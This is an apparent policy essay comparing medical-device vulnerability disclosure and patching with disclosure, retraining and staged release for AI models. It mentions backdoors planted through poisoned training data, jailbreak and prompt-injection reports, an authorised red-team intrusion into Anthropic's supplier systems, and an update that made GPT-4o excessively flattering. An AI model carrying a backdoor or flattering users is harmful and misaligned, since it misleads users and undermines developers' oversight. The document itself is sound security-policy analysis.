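MedCrypt sells security products to device manufacturers, so it has an interest in drawing attention to flaws. It seems to have kept the longest-running count of the US government's medical device advisories (now published through CISA, formerly under the name ICS-CERT). It counted 12 advisories covering 37 flaws before the FDA's guidance of December 2016, and 92 covering 232 flaws in roughly the four years after it. In a 2025 paper, MedCrypt reported that the rate of advisories was 386% higher than before the guidance.

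The rise in advisories seems to have ended some time ago. MedCrypt's earlier figures work out to about 0.3 advisories a month before the guidance and 1.9 a month in the first four years after it. A 386% increase from 0.3 would be about 1.5 a month, so if the company used the same baseline both times, advisories were coming out more slowly by 2024 than in those first four years.

An advisory requires someone to look for a flaw, find it, report it to a company that listens, and agree to publish, so the original jump does not show that devices had become less secure. A manufacturer with no advisories may have excellent products, or it may have nobody reading the security reports it receives. Of the 104 advisories in the 2021 count, 73 credited a researcher. Problems with user authentication, such as missing or weak passwords, accounted for 43% of flaws both before and after the guidance, roughly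 as one would expect if the devices stayed much the same and people reported more of their flaws. In the 2025 paper, four manufacturers accounted for half of all the flaws. Medcrypt interprets this as a divide between companies with active programmes and companies that lag behind, and the four could well be among the safer ones to buy from.

The guidance may not be the only cause, since the Muddy Waters affair and the WannaCry attack of 2017 drew researchers to medical devices in the same period. Some advisories also come without a patch, and hospitals then have to protect the device some other way. The share of advisories that mentioned a patch rose from 49% before the guidance to 79% by 2021, but patch references then fell by 22% in 2024.

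### Flaws in AI software

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) needs little change for the software that trains or serves a model. If the library that loads the weights has a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the server, a researcher can send the maintainers a file that triggers it. A company that hosts its own model can install the fix within hours of its release, so CVD should work better for this software than it did for medical pumps.

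The number of projects involved is more likely to be the weak point. In November 2026 the security firm Alt Security described flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic that AI assistants use to interact with other computer systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that all five flaws the firm had made public had fixes, while many of the dozens more it had reported privately had not yet been fixed. Publicity may have prompted the fixes, or Alt Security may have withheld the details until fixes were ready, in line with CVD. Either way, a company that connects its model to other people's tools depends on how quickly each tool's developer responds.

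### Flaws in a model's behaviour

Suppose a researcher finds that a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses when a question contains a certain odd phrase. The company tries the phrase and gets a sensible answer. The researcher may still be right, because a model's output can vary from run to run, and the company may have changed the model or its instructions since. A convincing report would have to give a rate (say, 14 bad answers in 200 attempts), the date, the settings and the full text of the conversations. Even then, an outsider usually can't see exactly which version of the model produced the answers.

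If the company does reproduce the problem, it still won't know the cause. The phrase could have an odd effect by accident, or it could trigger a backdoor that someone planted through poisoned data. A planted trigger would mean that someone had got at the company's training data or systems, and there might be other triggers. Outsiders sometimes catch tampering in ordinary software by noticing odd behavior. An engineer found the XZ backdoor in 2024 after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long and tracing the delay to the malicious code. But someone who notices a strange answer from a model can't trace the cause without the weights and the training data, so the company would have to take over the investigation.

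It may also be unclear whom to tell. Models from different companies often share a base model or similar training data, so a trick that fools one may fool many. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes a team that told the providers of several commercial language models about an attack using invisible characters. The team got little response, and most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time. With Log4j, one group of maintainers could write a corrected version for everyone, but a researcher who finds a weakness common to ten companies' models needs each company to fix it separately and keep it secret in the meantime.

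The severity of a flaw in a model depends on how people use the model. The FDA similarly distinguishes a flaw in a thermometer's reading from a flaw in an insulin pump's dosing. But a device manufacturer knows what its pump is for, while the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a customer has connected it to a pharmacy's ordering system. The customer may therefore be better placed to rate the flaw, provided someone tells them about it.

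The company can train the model further, which may make the bad answers rarer without eliminating them, or add a filter, which may block the exact phrase that triggers them but miss a paraphrase. Publishing the details of a pump's flaw does little harm once most hospitals have patched it, but publishing a phrase that makes a model misbehave gives everyone an attack that may still work with a few words changed. If the company publishes nothing, though, customers will go on trusting the model with tasks it shouldn't have. A sensible compromise is probably to describe the kind of failure and the uses it affects, but withhold the exact phrase.

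### What AI companies accept

Piao and his co-authors examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 96 companies (36%) had no channel for reports, and only 18% had policies that mentioned AI flaws. The policies that dealt with AI treated different flaws very differently.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a conventional security goal | Reading another customer's data | 91% |
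| Model extraction | Copying a model by asking it many questions | 90% |
| Adversarial example | An input altered slightly to cause a wrong answer | 80% |
| Prompt injection | Commands hidden in a document the model reads | 71% |
| Harmful output | Abusive or dangerous text | 45% |
| Jailbreak | A prompt that gets past the model's safety training | 27% |
| Hallucination | A confident false statement | 17% |

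The companies seem to accept reports that fit their existing security process. Rejecting reports of hallucinations is defensible, because they are so common that they could fill up a reporting channel. Rejecting reports of harmful output and jailbreaks is riskier, because a company could miss a backdoor whose first visible sign might be a harmful answer that the safety training should have prevented. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these companies. Most concerned harmful content, while the policies concentrated on technical attacks.

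Model developers tended to be clearer than other companies about AI reports. In the study, 17% of the companies, typically model providers, specified which AI reports they wanted. Another 44%, typically firms that build applications on top of models, accepted security reports but did not mention AI. The remaining 39% rejected AI reports or had no reporting channel.

Legal protection is also patchier for AI research than for device research. A researcher can buy a second-hand pump and take it apart at home, but has to study a hosted model through an account that the company can close. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into harmful behaviour in AI models, largely because it thought the obstacle was companies' control over their own services, not copyright law. A safe harbour for AI research would therefore have to protect researchers from losing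 their accounts as well as from lawsuits.

*Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, argued for applying ordinary disclosure policy to attacks such as data poisoning. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argued that models need their own process. They proposed longer model cards, an independent panel to judge reports, automated checks of whether a claimed flaw is real, and a scope that could expand over time. A panel would help when the company and the researcher disagree over whether a bad answer counts as a flaw. Such disagreements are rare when the flaw is that a pump accepts commands from unauthorized people.

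According to CMU, a more recent system called FLARE-AI can pass a report to the platform that CERT/CC already uses for software flaws. Specialists there review the report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. This should help a researcher whose finding affects ten companies, since one coordinator can contact them all, but it doesn't address the lack of a patch.

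### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the test took place under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. The agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for sales, human resources and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about advanced models.

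Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems but said that it never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also claimed Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to the outside tools.

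*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a summary of Washington Post reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the fullest account of the dispute. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. It had notified the vulnerable software's suppliers and did not name them publicly. Anthropic disabled the affected tools until the suppliers confirmed a fix. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the draft report at the newspaper's request, thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

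Like MedSec, Cathedral stood to gain from a dramatic story, because it sells security tools to companies and government agencies. But it reported the flaws to Anthropic and the suppliers, and they fixed them, so the central part of CVD worked. The dispute was about conduct and publicity. Anthropic's complaint about incomplete disclosure is the more serious one where tampering is concerned, because a company that doesn't know everything an intruder did, even a friendly one, can't be sure it has restored everything.

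The case also shows a gap in safe harbours. Anthropic can permit researchers to test its own systems, but it probably can't permit them to attack a supplier's product, and the supplier may have no programme. Hospitals have much the same problem when a researcher wants to test a pump on their network. A developer that wants outsiders to find the indirect routes to its training machines would need to arrange permission with its suppliers in advance, perhaps in the purchasing contract.

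### Cryptographic findings that stayed secret

AI companies also find flaws in technology built by others. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it on what to reveal. They describe the weaknesses as mathematical and say they are not an immediate threat to the public. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

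The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) pointed out that the two companies also didn't name the affected algorithms. Three days earlier, the government had issued two notices that seemed to disagree. In one, three federal bodies including the National Security Agency found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

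Coordinated vulnerability disclosure depends on somebody being able to fix the flaw. No single maker can fix a widely used cryptographic algorithm, so every organisation that uses it has to replace it. Post-quantum standards based on different mathematics already exist as replacements, but switching takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. An embargo until everyone had switched would last far longer than 90 days, while immediate full disclosure would leave nearly everyone exposed.

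The partial advisory is a reasonable answer to this. An organisation can start moving to the new standards without knowing which of the old algorithms is weak, but it needs that information to decide which systems to move first. For instance, the statement doesn't specify whether the weaknesses affect the digital signatures that protect updates and weights files from tampering.

Outsiders can't confirm the findings either. In July, Anthropic had published two earlier results in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), including an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Neither result affected any system in use, so publishing them was fairly safe. A blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results (2026)*, explains that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovered keys. For the December findings,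 the public has to rely on statements from the two companies and the government. Secrecy also may not last long, because two companies made such discoveries separately and a third could do the same.

### Deadlines when AI finds the flaws

Embargoes rest on the assumption that nobody else will find the flaw before the maker has fixed it. To use invented numbers, if the chance of somebody else finding it is 2% a month, the chance over a three-month embargo is about 6%, which most people would accept in return for a tested patch. If researchers and criminals with AI tools raise the monthly chance to 20%, the three-month chance is 49%. There are signs that the chance is rising. *LLM-driven security reports disrupt coordinated disclosure*, a 2026 summary of an article from the Linux news site LWN, reports that software maintainers are seeing different people discover the same flaws within the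 embargo period. It suggests that coordinated disclosure may become "a thing of the past".

Maintainers also have more reports to handle. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, complained of a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers who use large language models to search for flaws. Maintainers were using similar tools to write fixes and advisories. Stanley worried that their use of these tools could endanger embargoes, presumably because a maintainer who pastes an unpublished flaw into a public AI service has shared it with another company.

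So there is pressure to shorten deadlines, because flaws stay secret for less time, and to lengthen them, because the people who write the fixes are overworked. No single deadline will suit everyone. An AI company that hosts its own model and employs a security team could reasonably accept a week or two for a flaw in its serving software. A volunteer who maintains a library that the same company uses for training may need months, unless the company sends a tested patch with the report. AI tools could help, since whoever uses one to find a flaw can often use it to draft the fix. A device maker can't move as fast, because it has to make sure the fix won't hurt a patient.

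A disclosure deadline puts pressure on a company to fix a flaw in its model's behaviour, but does not ensure that it will have a reliable fix to release. By day 90 the company might have a filter, a partly retrained model or a warning to customers about what the model should not control. Researchers could still insist that it issue the warning by a fixed date, even if it has not found the cause of the flaw.

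## Fixing flaws when the fix can do harm

Once a manufacturer has confirmed a flaw, it has to decide whether to change the product and how quickly. A failed update to an office computer loses somebody a morning's work, but one to a pacemaker may leave the patient's heart without support. Device makers therefore compare the danger of the flaw with the danger of the repair. AI developers need to make the same comparison. A faulty update to a hosted model is easier to undo than one to a pacemaker, but it can reach every user on the same day.

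### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

In its 2016 guidance, the FDA turned this comparison into a procedure. The manufacturer rates how easily a flaw can be exploited and how severely patients could be harmed, then combines the ratings to classify the risk. The risk is controlled if the remaining chance of harm to patients is acceptably low, and otherwise uncontrolled. The FDA wants a definite answer even in doubtful cases, so when the likelihood of an attack is unknown, it accepts a reasonable worst-case estimate, or even the assumption that an attack is certain. It prefers a scoring system, probably because assuming the worst every time would make all flaws look equally urgent.

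Two of the FDA's examples involve the same fault, an unused communication port left open on the device. In the first, the device's design prevents anyone from loading new firmware (its built-in software) remotely, so an attacker would need physical access. Because this risk is controlled, the manufacturer can close the port in a routine update, which it generally does not have to report as a correction. In the second, the risk is uncontrolled because the device has no such protection, and an attacker could replace the firmware and make the device unsafe.

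The FDA's offer not to enforce its reporting rule, which applies to uncontrolled risks, has four conditions:

- The manufacturer knows of no deaths or serious injuries linked to the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it tells customers, describes any interim protections and draws up a plan for a fix.
- Within 60 days of learning of the flaw, it produces a fix, checks that it works and distributes it.
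- It takes an active part in an information sharing organisation and gives that organisation its messages to customers.

So the deadlines are conditions for avoiding a formal report, and a manufacturer that needs 90 days of testing can take that time if it files a report. In another example, the maker of an implant with a fixed password distributes an emergency patch within 60 days but still has to file one, because the company does not belong to a sharing organisation. For both deadlines, the FDA adds that a protection should not create more risk than the original flaw did.

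Two deadlines let a manufacturer warn people before it knows how to repair the product. In one case the FDA describes, the company tells hospitals within 30 days to disconnect a device from the network, which temporarily controls the risk, and distributes a patch within 60 days.

Section 524B, the 2023 law on new connected devices, makes a similar split but doesn't set a number of days. Manufacturers must provide patches for known unacceptable flaws on a regular cycle they can justify. They must provide patches for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside the cycle. According to the FDA, the cycle's length should depend mainly on risk, so a surgical robot would usually need a shorter cycle than a thermometer. But the manufacturer also has to consider whether an attacker could use the thermometer to reach other equipment.

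### The Abbott pacemaker update

In August 2017, a year after Muddy Waters publicised flaws in St. Jude Medical's heart devices, the FDA approved new firmware for St. Jude's pacemakers. Abbott owned the company by then. The FDA's notice, reproduced in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, covered 465,000 implanted devices in the US. An attacker could use the flaws to drain a pacemaker's battery or make it pace the heart wrongly. The attacker would have to be highly skilled and near the patient, and no attack code was public, according to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017). The FDA knew of no patients harmed this way.

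Patients had to visit a clinic for the update. It took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute. St. Jude's earlier firmware updates gave some idea of what could go wrong, and the last column of this table applies their failure rates to all 465,000 devices.

| Malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Expected number if every device were updated |
|---|---|---|
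| Old firmware reloaded after an incomplete update | 0.161% | 749 |
| Programmed settings lost | 0.023% | 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

The first malfunction does little harm because it leaves the patient's pacemaker as it was, with the flaw unfixed. A doctor can re-enter lost settings, and the FDA advised doctors to print or save them before the update. Complete loss of function could kill a patient whose heart depends on the pacemaker. For these patients, the FDA suggested doing the update where temporary pacing and a replacement device are available.

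### Finding the break-even point

CISA advised doctors to consider the risk of an attack along with the risk of the update, but did not say how. A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker will harm the patient through the flaw during the remaining life of the device, and *A* the severity of that harm. Let *q* be the chance that the update will cause a harmful malfunction, and *B* the severity of that. If the update removes the flaw completely, the doctor should install it when

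*p* × *A* > *q* × *B*, which is the same as *p* > *q* × (*B* / *A*).

If an attack and a failed update would be equally bad, *B* / *A* is 1 and the break-even chance of attack is 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000. Across all 465,000 patients, that is about 14 harmful attacks. Anyone who expected fewer than 14 over the life of the devices would have had a reason not to update them.

If having a replacement ready makes complete failure of a pacemaker only a tenth as harmful, the break-even falls from 0.003% to 0.0003%, or between one and two patients in the whole group. If losing the pacemaker's settings is a hundredth as bad as complete failure, counting those losses raises the original break-even only to about 0.0032%.

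The break-even also differs between patients. A pacemaker with a nearly empty battery leaves less time for an attack, and its replacement would come with the new firmware already installed. A politician might face a greater risk of attack than most patients. The FDA and Abbott told doctors to consider the age of the device, the patient's dependence on it and the patient's wishes. They also advised against removing pacemakers as a precaution, presumably because surgery is much riskier than a three-minute update. Doctors could raise the update at the next scheduled visit, since waiting a few months adds only a few months' worth of *p*.

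The weakness of the calculation is that nobody had a good estimate of *p*. St. Jude could count failed updates, but there were no known attacks on patients.

Many patients did not get the update. Woods and colleagues cite a study in which 25% of patients received it at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. That result is reassuring about common problems but not about complete failure, which was expected only once in about 33,000 updates. More than four years after the firmware came out, Qian, Channels and colleagues (2022) reported in *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* that 24% of eligible Abbott devices, including both pacemakers and defibrillators, had received the update. Many of the decisions to wait were probably sensible, given how unlikely an attack seemed.

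But Qian and colleagues also describe a harm that the simple calculation leaves out. Abbott had patched nearly all the active home monitors remotely, while most implants still had old firmware. One patient's defibrillator connected to and disconnected from a patched monitor repeatedly in a short period. No attacker was involved, but the defibrillator treated this as a possible cyberattack and went into backup mode, in which it would shock any heart rhythm above 146 beats per minute. The patient had a condition that could push the heart rate above 150, and received two shocks that were probably unnecessary. Almost 75% of the affected defibrillators had the same mismatch between monitor and firmware. This was a single case, but it shows that leaving half of a system unpatched can itself be dangerous, and the *p* × *A* side of the calculation should include that danger.

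### How long hospitals take

The FDA's 60-day limit covers the time until the manufacturer distributes the fix. Hospitals can take much longer to install it. A widely repeated figure puts the average delay for critical updates to hospital equipment at 491 days, but its origin is unclear.

Hodson (2026) repeated the 491-day figure in an article about a Siemens Healthineers research contract, citing *Operation Patchlight* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The essay, by Miles Brundage, links to June 2024 slides from ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, beside its hospital statistics. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE Questions and Answers* directs applicants for the agency's hospital patching programme to the same slides. In CyberScoop's *DARPA believes AI Cyber Challenge could upend patching* (2025), Jennifer Roberts, an ARPA-H official, attributes the figure to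 industry data and defines it as the time between a patch becoming available and its deployment in hospitals. A few months later, the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, contrasted the figure with 60 to 90 days in most other industries, CyberScoop reported.

None of these accounts reports who collected the data, how many hospitals took part, or what happened to devices that never received the patch. ARPA-H is more cautious in its own description of the programme, writing that health care technology "can take over a year to patch at scale". The number probably doesn't support a stronger conclusion than that.

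Measured repair times depend heavily on the counting method. SecurityBrief UK reported on a study in which health care organisations took a median of 58 days to resolve serious security findings, but resolved only 57.4% of them. Clearing half of the outstanding findings took 244 days. The 58-day median apparently leaves out the findings that nobody fixed. Security findings are not the same as device patches, so these results neither confirm nor refute the 491-day figure.

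The reasons for delays in patching medical devices are better documented than how long the delays last. According to ECRI's *Software Patches for Medical Devices*, a patch that the manufacturer has not validated can make a device faulty or disrupt other equipment that exchanges data with it. Hospitals therefore can't install the operating system vendor's patch as soon as it comes out. Even after the manufacturer approves the patch, there may be no evidence that it works with a particular hospital's other equipment, as an official explained in Healthcare Brew's *A pro explains how to upgrade patch management in healthcare* (2024). Someone may also have to go to each device to install the patch.

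Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues (2025), in *Patching Up*, interviewed 23 people at nine health care organisations and three manufacturers, and collected data on updates to 25 devices. They found patching so laborious and costly that they doubt the conventional approach can succeed in health care without overwhelming the sector. The sample is small, but the findings suggest that shorter deadlines for manufacturers would do little for patients unless hospitals also got more staff or easier updates.

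### Patching the software that serves a model

A company that hosts an AI model avoids most of these problems. It usually has many identical servers, so it can take one out of use, patch it, replay some recorded questions and compare the answers. If the patch fails, the company can reinstall the old version. In the break-even calculation, *B* is small because the damage from a failed patch is usually brief and reversible, so patching makes sense even when the chance of attack is low.

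*To Patch or Not to Patch* (Nurse, 2025) reports that Australia's cyber security agency recommends patching internet-facing services within two weeks, or within 48 hours if working attack code exists. An AI company could reasonably aim to patch its own servers faster. Companies in general are much slower. Their median time to patch critical flaws was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026).

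Few measurements show how quickly inference servers are patched. One comes from the security company Wiz, which in 2024 found a serious flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines. The developers released a fix within three days of the report, but about a month later Wiz still found many vulnerable Ollama servers exposed to the internet. This single scan does not give an average delay, but it suggests that organisations running a model themselves can be slow to patch even when the fix is free and no patient depends on the server.

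Quick patching has its own dangers. Nurse lists bad patches among the reasons organisations hesitate to patch, and cites a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike that caused widespread outages in 2024. CrowdStrike had sent the update to customers everywhere at about the same time. If the company had started with a small group, it would probably have noticed the crashes before most customers received the update.

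A change to serving software can also affect a model's answers while the weights stay the same. A new version of a numerical library may round numbers differently, which can occasionally change which word the model picks next. Anthropic described a more serious case in a September 2025 review of three faults in its serving infrastructure. At the worst point, one fault sent 16% of requests for one model to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the drop in quality that users were reporting. AI developers should therefore test the model's answers after a software patch, as well as check that the server runs.

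### Changing the weights

If the flaw is in the weights, the developer has to retrain the model or replace it with another version. An engineer can often tell which functions in a pump's software a patch affects, but retraining adjusts many weights that the model uses for many different tasks, so improving one behavior may make another worse.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured such changes by giving the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. The June version of GPT-4 also wrapped its code in extra formatting more often, so fewer of its answers would run unedited. Some of this was a change in style rather than a loss of ability, and a user could have stripped out the formatting, but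 a customer's program that expected plain code would still have broken. The models are old now, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but asking both versions the same questions is still a useful method.

Retraining can also weaken a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained a small Llama 2 model further on ordinary, harmless instructions. The share of dangerous requests it complied with rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Developers can reduce this effect by including safety examples in the new training data, but the researchers included none in this test. A company that retrains a model quickly to remove one bad behaviour could therefore make it more likely to comply with dangerous requests.

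In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. Standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. The company did not test specifically for flattery before release. It began to withdraw the update three days after launch, and the withdrawal took about a day. OpenAI could do this quickly because it hosted the model, whereas no pacemaker manufacturer could reverse an update to hundreds of thousands of implants that fast. But hosting the model did not help OpenAI notice the problem sooner, and users had the faulty version in the meantime.

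Restoring an old version also restores its flaws. If a developer retrains a model to remove a backdoor and the new version gives bad medical advice, rolling back would restore the backdoor. The developer should keep a third option ready, such as an older model without the backdoor or a version of the service with fewer features. None of this works for published weights, because the developer cannot recall them.

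Two deadlines like the FDA's would suit flaws in weights fairly well, although this is an inference and the right number of days would differ. A developer could commit to warning customers and adding a filter within a few days, then take several weeks to retrain and test. This would reduce the pressure to rush out altered weights. The Abbott defibrillator case suggests testing the filter with every version of the model still in use, because a filter written for the new model may block harmless answers from the old one.

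### Staged release and re-evaluation

Staged release means giving an update to a small share of users first and extending it if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a model answers 10 million questions a day, and an update introduces a serious error into one answer in 10,000. If the developer takes three days to notice, users receive 3,000 bad answers if everyone has the update, compared with 30 if only 1% of users have it.

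Staged release leaves the other 99% with the old flaw for longer. A small trial also produces fewer errors to notice. Ten bad answers a day among 100,000 could easily escape attention unless somebody is looking for that kind of error. A small trial may also never trigger a backdoor, so staged release protects users much better from common accidents than from tampering.

Before the trial, the developer should run the new model on the full set of tests, including those that seem unrelated to the repair, and compare the results with the old model's question by question. Two versions could each get 900 of 1,000 questions right, but the new one might fail 40 that the old one passed and pass 40 that the old one failed. A hospital that relied on the model for the first 40 would now get wrong answers, even though the total score had not changed. For a repair after tampering, the developer also needs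 tests that the attacker could not have altered.

### Change control plans for AI-enabled devices

Medical regulation has a formal version of this for devices that contain AI. A manufacturer may want to retrain such a device many times, and a new FDA application for every significant change would be slow. The FDA can instead approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, which lets the manufacturer make the changes in the plan without new applications. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

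A plan has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining a program that detects bleeding in brain scans so that it also works with a new brand of scanner. It then explains how it will collect the data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, and states the results the new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. If the retrained program does not achieve the required results, the manufacturer should not release it under the plan.

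AI developers outside medicine could adopt the practice of setting the pass mark before they see the result. A team that has spent a month on a repair will be tempted to excuse a slightly worse score on something else, and a target written in advance makes that harder. The plans are less useful in an emergency, because a manufacturer that discovers poisoned training data may need a change that it did not foresee and the plan does not cover.

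The FDA's 2026 guidance asks for less documentation when a change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and it includes in that category algorithm changes that leave the software's structure and connections alone. On a plain reading, this could cover a retrained model. But retraining brings in new data and uses the training machines again, which gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the weights. It would be safer to treat every set of retrained weights as a change that may affect security.

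### Cheap exploitation and the timing of patches

The pacemaker calculation was close because an attack seemed so unlikely. AI tools that find flaws and write attack code make attacks on many other products more likely. An executive at the security firm Dream told Axios that his team had watched an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed and aim it at government customers. That is one company's account of one attack, but other evidence is consistent with it. Nurse cites research in which attackers exploited 25% of high-risk flaws on the day of publication. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that these two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network cheaply and without human help. The test network had no active defenders and the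 models' safeguards were off, so a real break-in would probably be harder.

How long a company should test a patch depends on how much testing reduces the risk of harm and how likely an attack is in the meantime. Suppose ten days of testing cuts the chance of a harmful patch from 5% to 1%, and a harmful patch is about as bad as an attack. If the chance of an attack is 0.1% a day, waiting ten days adds a risk of about 1%, which is less than the four percentage points that testing removes, so the tests are worth it. At 5% a day, the risk over ten days is about 40%, and the company should patch almost at once.

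This change affects some products more than others. AI may help someone write an attack on a pacemaker, but a person or a radio transmitter still has to be near the patient. By contrast, an attacker can try thousands of inference servers over the internet from one place. So the break-even point has probably moved a lot for AI companies' servers but only a little for implants. Devices on a hospital network are in between, depending on how well the hospital isolates them.

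Attackers may not need an advisory to find a flaw. RSA Conference describes two open-source libraries whose developers put a fix in the public code before its importance for security was widely known. The developers of one library took 76 days to release the fix, and those of the other had not released it. An attacker with an AI tool could compare the old and new code to work out the flaw while product manufacturers were still waiting for a version to test. Manufacturers then have to build and validate their own updates, and hospitals have to find time to install them.

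Defenders can also use AI to write fixes. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a contest in which automated systems searched 54 million lines of code for 70 planted flaws. They found 54 and patched 43. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws and patched 11 of them. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. In a later OpenAI project, *Patch the Planet*, security engineers with AI tools found hundreds of issues in 19 open-source projects and merged dozens of patches, while many more issues were still in the disclosure process. Defenders still seem to find flaws faster than they can get fixes accepted.

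Testing patches faster would help more than writing them faster, because a company could wait less without increasing the risk of a bad patch. The contest systems had to check their own patches, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that this ability may be especially valuable to operators of customised equipment, who often struggle to test updates. In the Siemens project that Hodson describes, researchers plan to simulate a hospital's devices, staff and patients to find the least disruptive time to install each patch. Neither approach has yet been shown to cut hospital delays from more than a year to days.

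When a fix can't be tested quickly enough, an organization can reduce the danger in the meantime. A hospital might disconnect a pump from the network, and an AI company might switch off file uploads for an afternoon if the flaw is in the code that reads them. The FDA's 30-day step follows this reasoning, but an internet-facing server may now need such protection within hours. If the flaw is in a model's weights, the developer can add a filter while it retrains the model, but it would have to keep testing the filter because automated attackers can quickly search for prompts that get around it.

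## Delivering updates safely and checking what runs

Even a well-tested fix is dangerous if somebody can replace it before it reaches the product. Medtronic learned this from a network it had built to make updates easier. Device makers now have a fairly standard set of checks against this, and most of these checks suit model weights well. But they cover only the file, so once a server has loaded the weights into memory, a developer has to rely on weaker methods.

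### The CareLink programmers

Doctors adjust an implanted pacemaker or defibrillator with a computer called a programmer. Two Medtronic programmers, the CareLink 2090 and the CareLink Encore, could download new software from the company over the internet through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that should keep outsiders away from the traffic. But SecurityWeek reported that the programmers did not check that they were still connected to the VPN before starting a download. Medtronic (2018) warned hospitals that an attacker might use a download to install non-Medtronic software on a programmer, which could then harm a patient.

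Medtronic's *Security bulletins* (2018) credit two outside researchers, Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts, with finding the flaws. The company published its first bulletin in February 2018 but left the network open. Further work with the researchers and the FDA showed that an attacker might be able to exploit some of the flaws remotely, and on 11 October Medtronic closed the network to the programmers. A company representative then had to update each programmer from a USB stick. Doctors could keep using the programmers in the meantime, because adjusting an implant doesn't require an internet connection.

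Medtronic reopened the network in January 2020, more than 15 months later. Its *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2020) told customers that the company had dealt with the flaws but did not explain how. Medtronic knew of no attack and no harm to patients.

Closing the network was probably right, since Medtronic could deliver updates another way. But it must have slowed every later update, including security updates. The underlying mistake was relying on the connection to protect the file. If the programmers had accepted only software with a valid Medtronic signature, a dropped VPN would have mattered much less.

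A secure update route also doesn't protect a device's other connections. Menon recounts that in March 2019 the FDA warned that the radio link between Medtronic's programmers and some of its implants had no encryption or authentication. An attacker near the patient might have been able to interfere with the implant without altering the programmer's software.

### Signatures, keys, start-up checks and version numbers

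To sign an update, a manufacturer calculates the file's hash, the short fingerprint that component inventories also record, and encodes it with a private key that only the manufacturer has. The device holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. Before installing the update, the device recalculates the hash, compares it with the signed one and rejects the file if they differ. Because of this check, it makes little difference whether the file came over a VPN, on a USB stick or from a server that an intruder controlled.

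An attacker who could replace the public key in the device could make it accept any update, so the manufacturer stores the key, or a hash of it, in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite. The manufacturer keeps the private key in separate hardware that signs files on request but never releases the key. This prevents theft of the key, but an intruder in the manufacturer's network might still get the hardware to sign a malicious file, so a second employee should have to approve each signature.

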